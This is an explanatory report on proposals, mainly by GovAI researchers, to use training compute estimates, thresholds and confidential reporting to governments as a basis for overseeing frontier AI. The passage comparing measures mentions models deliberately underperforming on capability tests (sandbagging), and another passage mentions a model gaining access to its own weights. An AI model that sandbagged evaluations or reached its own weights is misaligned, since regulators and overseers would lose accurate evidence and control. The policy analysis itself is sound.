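# GovAI Researchers on Training Compute Disclosure as a Basis for AI Oversight

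## Why computing power can be measured and reported

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In 2023 and 2024, a group of researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that governments should pay attention to this number. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so the figure gives an early indication of which ones deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that supplies the chips can check it afterwards. The researchers mostly wanted developers to report the figure to a government body, usually in confidence, rather than publish it.

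### The researchers

GovAI is a non-profit research organisation that was based in Oxford when the papers appeared. The author notes to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), by Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, describe Lennart Heim as the research fellow who led GovAI's work on compute and Markus Anderljung as its head of policy. Leonie Koessler, who wrote with Heim on legal thresholds, listed GovAI and the European New School of Digital Studies in Frankfurt (Oder) as her affiliations. Janet Egan, his co-author on cloud companies, was at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim also worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, from January 2024 to December 2025, which overlaps with the 2024 papers he signed as a GovAI researcher. GovAI's page *Lennart Heim* lists him as an adjunct fellow.

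In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the paper's nineteen authors, five listed OpenAI as an affiliation and four listed GovAI, while others came from universities including Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal. They did not all endorse every claim, and they did not write on behalf of their institutions. The five OpenAI affiliations are a reason for some caution, because such rules would cover the company. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called that suspicion "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary for GovAI's website.

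### How to count the operations

Developers usually express training compute as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware performs these operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

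There are two ways to reach the total for a whole model. The developer can work from the model's design. A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each token requires about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model (one multiplication and one addition). It requires about four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to change each parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

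training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula includes only their active parameters. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the total would fall to a tenth, 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer chooses all these quantities before the run starts, so Heim and Koessler recommended a method based on the model's architecture and the amount of data.

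The alternative is to work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Much of the loss comes from waiting for data from memory or other chips. The A100 figure above assumes full utilisation, so it is a maximum. At an assumed 40 per cent, the 400-billion-parameter model would occupy about 48,000 A100s for ten weeks. An outsider who knew the number of chips and weeks but guessed 30 per cent utilisation would estimate 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter too low.

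The two methods use different records. Developers hold the parameter and token counts, and may regard both as trade secrets. Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert those hours into total operations. A government could in principle compare the totals from the two methods.

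Neither count is exact. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for counting, which they conceded might be a problem for regulators. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That reasoning works for telling very large runs from ordinary ones, but less well for a model close to a legal limit, where counts of 2.7 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 could fall on opposite sides. The type of operation also matters, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. Heim and Koessler therefore counted all operations, whether floating-point or not.

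Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the first large run in which a model learns from a broad body of data, and leave out post-training, which covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They argued that research relating compute to performance deals with pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version would be a heavy burden. By contrast, a recital in the European Union's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

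The argument that later stages account for a small percentage of spending is the most vulnerable of these. It is based on models up to 2024 and would fail if developers moved a large share of their spending to those stages. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Unless the rules state which stages count, two developers could report accurately and still give figures that are not comparable.

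### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons for governing AI through compute. The first was its importance, since the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The second was feasibility, which they based on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes a lot of equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a large grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and because two users cannot have the same processing time at once. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and anyone with access can count them. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography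 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Other ingredients of AI compare poorly on these measures. After a developer publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and did not succeed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can track people. Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients as follows:

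| Ingredient | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to quantify | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The ranking is plausible, but a "high" in the compute row does not mean that governments know where the chips are. The paper acknowledged part of the difficulty, noting that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a satellite image of an ordinary data centre does not show whether anyone is training AI there.

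Events in 2026 exposed a more serious gap. US export controls ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up there. That is about sixty times the power of the 20,000-chip cluster described above. In December 2026, US senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) called his answers evasive and concluded that the number was still unknown.

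So although chipmaking is concentrated, governments still lack a reliable count of chips once intermediaries have resold them. They also cannot exclude a user without knowing who the user is. These problems would be much larger for a scheme meant to find a developer that wanted to stay hidden than for the reporting considered here, which mainly concerns known companies that own their chips or rent them openly.

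### Counting chips and counting a model's operations

"Quantifiable" has two meanings in this literature, which Sastry and colleagues distinguished in a footnote. It can refer to a company's hardware (how many chips the company has, how fast they are and how well they connect to one another) or to the number of operations used to train a model. The claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is strongest for hardware. For models, Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in the same footnote that methods of measurement were not yet fully standardised.

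An inspector who knows what hardware an owner has can work out the limit on what that owner could have trained. A cluster of 20,000 A100s cannot perform more than about 3.8 × 10^24 operations in a week, so it would need at least nine and a half weeks to train the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, and in practice a good deal longer. If the owner has had the chips for only a month, the inspector can rule that model out. But the inspector cannot tell from the hardware alone what the owner did train. Over half a year, the cluster might have been used to train one large model or fifty small ones, or to answer customers' questions. To find out which, a government needs the developer's own account or the records of whoever runs the data centre.

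### What reporting would let governments see

Sastry and colleagues thought that compute could strengthen three capacities of government: knowing who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influencing who gets computing power and for what purposes (allocation), and responding when someone breaks a rule (enforcement). Reporting provides visibility, and a government could adopt it without rationing chips or building controls into them. Enforcement, however, would be difficult without some visibility first.

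If a law requires safety measures during training, officials can penalise a breach only if they find out about it. They also need some warning of upcoming models. According to Sastry and colleagues, before October 2023 the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the developer announced it publicly. Executive Order 14110 then required companies to notify the government of their largest training runs, including planned ones, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

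Governments have several ways to learn who has computing power and how it is used. The easiest is to use public information, such as company statements and the size of data centres, which gives a rough idea of who has the most compute even when developers don't disclose figures for individual models. A registry of AI chips would record each transfer from manufacturer to seller to user, and mandatory reports on large training runs would show what the chips were used for. Sastry and colleagues also considered monitoring workloads, since a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. They regarded many of the technical tools for this as immature and warned that careless monitoring could expose private and commercial information. Reports to a regulator would also be sensitive and attractive to spies.

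Even when reports are required, the government still relies on the developer's word. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a talk to engineers and policy researchers in Washington, Heim (2025) said of verifying what AI companies were doing, "Right now we just kind of trust them." He thought this might be acceptable for now, but wanted more work on verification. His remark is more cautious than the 2024 paper's "easily", and more accurate, because the means of checking the simple arithmetic were still under development.

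### Why watch development as well as use

In most industries the law concentrates on products and their use. It bars the sale of goods that fail a standard, or makes the manufacturer pay for harm. Sastry and colleagues expected any system of AI oversight to include rules on deployment, but argued that these would not be enough against the most severe risks. This is a reason to oversee training as well, before anyone outside the company has used the model.

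The researchers argue in part that deployments are hard to find. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy may take only a few dozen. If a developer releases the model's weights (its trained parameters), or a thief steals them, copies can run in many places at once, some controlled by criminals or hostile states. No regulator could expect to find them all. A training run is much easier to observe because it is a single large event at a known kind of site.

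They also argued that the harm a model causes does not have to match how widely it is used. One user might obtain the design of a new pathogen and pass it on. A model that runs only inside the company that built it could still cause damage, for example by gaining access to private code or to its own weights. Rules that begin at public release would miss this case. The rules on nuclear materials and on the chemicals needed for chemical weapons are precedents for controlling inputs where misuse could be catastrophic.

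The argument depends on the assumption that the models capable of severe harm are also the ones that take a great deal of compute to train. Heim and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. It predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. They concluded that compute is a suitable basis for governing a small number of very large models but may be the wrong one for specialised systems. More efficient algorithms create a similar difficulty, because they lower the compute needed for any given ability. Heim and colleagues responded that the most capable models would still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as additional compute kept improving models. This supports monitoring the most capable models, but it offers little protection against an older and still dangerous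 ability once it takes little compute to reproduce.

A further assumption is that the large training run determines most of what matters about a model. Sastry and colleagues noted that inexpensive changes after training can alter a model's behaviour and make it less safe. A report filed at the time of the run would not cover a change that a different company made six months later. The report is also useful only if officials have the staff and legal power to follow it up, since they cannot tell what a model can do from a figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

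## Using a training compute threshold to select models for scrutiny

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. In August 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that such a threshold was the best tool then available for identifying general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. They also argued that governments should use it for little else, because training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is.

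### Six features and a chain of weak links

Heim and Koessler based their case for a threshold on six features of training compute, including that it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out most start-ups and universities. At an assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or experiments.

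Compute is also hard to game. A developer that uses less compute with the same design and training method will get a weaker model, but it could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

The remaining feature, that compute tracks risk, is the most important and the most disputed. It depends on a chain:

training compute → loss → capabilities → risk

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, such as how badly a language model predicts the next token. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships in which loss falls as compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more.

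These links are all imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Risk also depends on circumstances outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler thought it impossible to say whether this reduces risk more than greater capability increases it.

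Each link in the chain from compute to risk is imprecise, and the uncertainty accumulates. If, for illustration, each of the three links were linear with a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler gave no such figure, but they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because of this accumulated uncertainty.

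### A filter, followed by tests

Their solution was to let a crude measure trigger only duties that are light and easy to lift, and to require better evidence for burdensome or lasting restrictions. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. Most safety measures would depend on the results. The developer might have to take a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, but could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

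Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out risk assessments. Heim and Koessler wanted most AI rules to apply regardless of compute, since even a small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants.

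*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the online publication Transformer, argues that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would burden start-ups most.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, since the tests will clear them, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to run the test that would reveal the danger. The filter therefore depends on new dangers appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer expected this because the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

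### Compute compared with other measures

Heim and Koessler rated several measures that a regulator might use instead:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
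| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

These are first-pass judgements by two people who favoured compute thresholds. The timing column is the least open to dispute, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does, but small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company can also choose favourable tests or make its model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. An outsider may have to repeat a test to verify its result.

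Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If new methods halve the compute needed to reach a given performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25. It is hard to choose which measure of performance to compare. Test loss is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of real-world impact, while benchmark scores have the same problems as capability tests. Verifying effective compute may also require a developer to reveal its algorithmic advances. Heim and Koessler thought the measure promising and suitable for companies' internal use, but advised regulators not to use it for now.

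### Choosing the level and changing it

A regulator can set the threshold above, at or below the frontier, which is the most compute anyone has used so far. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the range above the frontier at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the range at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and the range below it at 10^24 to 10^25. A threshold above the frontier focuses scrutiny on unprecedented models, whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss risky models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier lets governments check developers' claims about current models. A threshold below it gives a wider safety margin but also covers many models that will turn out to be harmless. The US executive order of 2023 set a threshold above the frontier (10^26 FLOP), and the EU's AI Act set one at the frontier (10^25 FLOP).

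Better algorithms soon change which models any compute threshold captures. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, matching today's 10^25 FLOP model would take only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. A regulator that wants to keep capturing models with the same ability would have to lower the threshold. But the same progress lets more companies reach that ability, so a lower threshold would draw in start-ups and academics and increase the regulator's workload, which is a reason to raise the threshold instead.

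A regulator might also raise the threshold if tests show that models above it are safe, or if society learns to cope with them. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a 10^25 FLOP model, but they do not change what the model can do. A regulator that raises the threshold because chips are cheaper therefore accepts more risk in return for less work.

So the direction in which the threshold should move depends on whether it is meant to follow the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Heim returned to the question in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study written with Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre. They chose to follow the frontier, and recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

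### How many models a threshold would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of models above fixed training compute thresholds will grow. Iyngkarran Kumar did the work as a fellow at GovAI, where Sam Manning was a researcher. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by a median factor of about 4.1 a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

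| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

According to the estimates they cite, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but inside the interval. This is a weak test, and it does not cover the later years, where the intervals are widest. Erben and colleagues were far less certain, and their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

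The counts also differ from the number of models a law would cover. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which omits some others, and counted models that may never be sold in the EU or the United States.

Even so, the forecasts show a problem with the plan to raise the EU's threshold. On the median forecast, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover 24 models by the end of 2026, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind, and 81 two years later. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of new models it covers steady. But it would make planning harder for developers, and leading companies could influence it through what they disclosed. It would also rise as the largest training runs grew, even if the models that fell below it were still dangerous.

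### Hooker's objection

The best-known critic is the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. Erben and colleagues summarise her as arguing that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Counting training compute alone also leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques. She found no clear scientific justification for a threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26, and expected fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly.

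Heim and Koessler accepted that some of these challenges were relevant. They mainly replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. A filter does not need to measure risk precisely if the models it selects are then tested. Erben and colleagues added that the EU can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or impact, and that regular reviews would keep the threshold up to date.

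The reply answers the charge that the threshold is imprecise better than the charge that it is arbitrary. A regulator that wants to catch the top 10 to 20 models can choose a number by counting models. That makes the number suit the regulator's workload, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous at that level of compute. The EU can designate smaller models, but this power helps only if officials learn about those models in some other way.

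### Reasoning models and the 2024 assumptions

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added little to the total. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In September 2024, a month after their paper, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It learned to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback on its answers.

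The assumption that later training would continue to use little compute proved wrong. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training the base model, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) cited reports that xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Heim and Koessler's rule would leave about half of that model's training compute uncounted.

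Leaving out half the total matters only for models fairly close to a threshold, since thresholds differ by factors of ten. A more serious problem is that a small amount of later training can change a model so much. Epoch AI, writing in 2025 with policy staff at Google DeepMind (a developer that such thresholds cover), compared o1 with GPT-4o, its probable base model. o1 scored 77 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 per cent. These scores also reflect the longer time o1 spent on each answer. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI believes that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

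Ord's example suggests the opposite, because Grok 4's much greater use of reinforcement learning did not seem to have improved it greatly. An operation can therefore improve a model a lot or very little depending on when in training it occurs, but a simple sum counts all operations equally.

Heim changed his advice on which computation to count. The 2025 study recommends counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including post-training, as well as computation that produces training material specific to that model. Its example of the second category is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it only about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

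The study's compute count excludes abandoned experiments and any synthetic data (text that other models generate) that developers could reuse elsewhere. Developers would also not have to track techniques in detail if those techniques together used less than 20 per cent of the total compute, unless the regulator asked. By Epoch AI's estimate, o1's reasoning training would have qualified for this exemption.

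Epoch AI considers even this kind of count incomplete. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. A full count would include the teacher's training, which the 2025 study leaves out when the teacher is a finished model. Epoch AI also points to the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and to tools such as web search that make a finished model more useful without further training. It doubts that a new threshold number would solve these problems, and recommends research into better measures alongside wider testing.

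### Compute used after training

Inference compute, the operations a model uses when it runs, raises a further difficulty. The 2025 study counts inference compute used in training but not after release, on the ground that the later use happens downstream of the developers whom thresholds target. Ord cited research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference, provided each tenfold increase was worth about 5.6 times more pre-training, which is within that range. However, the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, and few users would pay for the extra inference on every task. The risk is greatest when someone needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a weapon.

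Ord did not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models trained with a great deal of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable ones will probably still be large. He wanted regulators to test models with realistic amounts of inference. He also considered adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule less clear. It would also run counter to the 2025 study's proposal to raise the EU's threshold.

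As of September 2026, Ansari still considered thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient alone (*Beyond Training*, 2026). Ansari examined twenty ways to oversee models in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for fifteen, though none was adequate against a powerful state running its own models.

Change has also come faster than Heim and Koessler expected. They had allowed that pre-training might become less important, but only over an extended period. Within about a year, the 2025 study reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. The study also stated that a year earlier "we likely would not have anticipated" the shift towards post-training, and that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

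The largest training runs are still a sensible place to look for the most capable models, but training compute below the threshold is now much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### Selecting developers instead of models

If it is becoming harder to say which operations belong to a model, a regulator could select companies instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. Their approach would impose duties on a developer based on its size or its spending on AI, even if none of its training runs exceeded a compute threshold.

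This would avoid several of the problems above, because a large developer could not escape its duties by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or by releasing a small model distilled from a larger one. Ord thought it would also help with models that a company improves and uses internally, which outsiders may know nothing about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommended auditing whole companies, including their security and decision-making as well as their models. Its contributors included Ball, Ramakrishnan and several GovAI researchers, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

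Spending is not simple to measure either. The 2025 study considered a threshold based on training cost and found no standard for whether to include expenses such as salaries or failed experiments. A threshold based on a company's total budget would raise similar questions. It would also miss a small company that cheaply made someone else's published model dangerous, which a compute threshold handles badly too.

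The two approaches can work together. As Ord noted, California's AI safety law uses both compute and revenue to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. Under such a scheme, one large training run can bring a developer under the rules, and the duties can then extend to its smaller models and the systems it uses internally.

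## Reporting to governments compared with public disclosure

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, a law can require its developer to tell the government how much compute the training used. It can also require the developer to hand over safety information, such as test results, or to publish the compute figure. A law can impose any one of these duties without the others. California, for example, requires developers of very large models to publish safety information but not their training compute.

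The GovAI researchers argued for reporting on both compute and safety to governments. Heim and Koessler wanted developers above the threshold to notify a regulator and then test their models. Sastry and colleagues described mandatory reports of large training runs as one policy option, though they disagreed about which of their options were desirable. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that details of compute go only to governments. None of these proposals is a call for publication. Sastry and colleagues saw some benefit in secrecy, because it slows the spread of new capabilities to rival states.

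### What a report adds to an outside estimate

The clearest advantage of a report to a government is that it can cover a model a company has only planned. Outside analysts usually have to wait for a release, and they have nothing to examine if a company uses a model only internally.

A report can also be much more precise than an outside estimate. When developers publish enough detail, Epoch AI can calculate training compute with the usual formulas. Otherwise, it may have to estimate compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Using models whose compute is known, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then reads off the amount of compute that would match the other model's scores.

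Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's least certain category allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction, so an estimate of 3 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 10^24 to almost 10^27.

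By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also listed 22 models that were probably below the threshold but it could not rule out.

A regulator cannot assume that a newer model used more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI was fairly sure that GPT-5 used less, but not of how much compute each model used.

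Estimates of companies' total compute have improved since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But these totals combine research, training and serving customers, so they do not show how much compute went into any one model.

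A company is also accountable for its own report, but not for an analyst's guess. Kolt and colleagues suggested legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Reports might also help after an accident. Sastry and colleagues suggested that if officials could trace harmful outputs to a particular model, they could find out who had deployed it and work with the compute provider to shut it down.

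### Who would report what to whom

Kolt and colleagues gave the most detailed account of who should receive the information. The paper's ten authors included Anderljung and Heim from GovAI, as well as staff from Google DeepMind, which would have to file such reports.

They proposed that information about development and deployment should go only to government. This includes the architecture, compute, data and training techniques of current and upcoming runs, as well as how people use finished models. In the paper's cybersecurity example, it also includes the training hardware, the cloud providers and the location of the data centres.

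Information about risks and harms would go further, to other developers in the scheme and to independent experts in universities and civil society. This information includes safety test results, accidents, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. The same recipients would learn about mitigations, such as safeguards against misuse and security standards. An incident report to a competitor would describe what happened but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them, so a company could not learn about others' failures while hiding its own.

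The general public is not one of the recipients. The outside experts provide some independent scrutiny, but they would not see the compute figures.

The paper did not settle when reports should be due, or who should see a technique that can be both a safety measure and a commercial advance, such as one for making a model follow instructions. The authors also warned that requiring companies to report test results could discourage them from testing thoroughly. This is less of a problem for compute, because a developer has to plan and pay for a training run whether or not it has to report it.

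Kolt and colleagues wanted the receiving agencies to have strong information security, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and authority to act. They expected governments to need considerable time to develop these capacities. An agency without them could be unable to use or protect the reports it receives, even if the reports are accurate.

### The danger of collecting secrets in one place

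Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator holding reports from every leading developer would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". Some of the details are so sensitive that only selected employees within a company know them. An official who moved to a competing firm or another country could also take that knowledge along.

A rival can learn from a compute figure how much it would have to invest to reproduce a model. Fuller reports could do more damage by alerting competitors to methods they had not discovered. Reporting could then spread dangerous capabilities and intensify the race between developers, both of which the regulator wants to avoid.

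As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues advised governments to request only the information they need, receive it through secure channels and limit who can see it. They would exclude consumer-scale computing altogether. They also wanted legal limits on what regulators can request, with judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports on the regulator's activities. The public could then see how the regulator used its powers without learning the companies' secrets.

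In the longer term, the researchers hoped that new hardware and software could prove compliance while revealing almost nothing else, perhaps only a single yes or no. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons inspections, where "information barriers" confirm that a warhead matches its description without exposing its design. Similarly, an AI developer might prove only that a training run had stayed below 10^25 FLOP. This would protect the developer's secrets well, but the regulator would not know how far below the limit the run had stayed and would learn little about where frontier AI was heading.

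The warning applies more strongly to full technical reports than to a compute total alone. A total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP fits either a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens or one with 200 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion, so it gives a rival an idea of the budget but not the design. The total for a planned run is more sensitive because it also reveals the company's intentions.

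### The case for publication

If only the regulator has the training compute figures, outsiders cannot check its work. Researchers use these figures to study how quickly algorithms improve and how many models a threshold will catch, and governments draw on that research when they set thresholds. Kumar and Manning's forecasts relied on a public database in which many of the figures are estimates. With published figures, researchers could correct those estimates and test companies' claims about efficiency. The public could also see which models a law covers and ask why a company had not met its duties.

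Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that AI companies now matter so much to the economy that transparency about them is a public good, which helps reduce harm and promote competition. Their index scores companies on 100 items, nine of which concern compute and its environmental effects.

It found that few companies publish how much compute they use. Of the 13 companies scored, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine compute items. Nine of the 13 named their compute provider, the only compute item that most of them met. The developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it.

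Some companies used to publish more. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all topics fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, although the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the items and made several harder. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, noted that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google had released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

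IBM and Writer have published their compute and stayed in business, but they are weak evidence about the largest developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million, so they had much less to protect. Wan and colleagues suggested that companies investing heavily in compute may regard it as a competitive advantage. If so, the developers whose figures matter most to oversight are the least likely to disclose them voluntarily.

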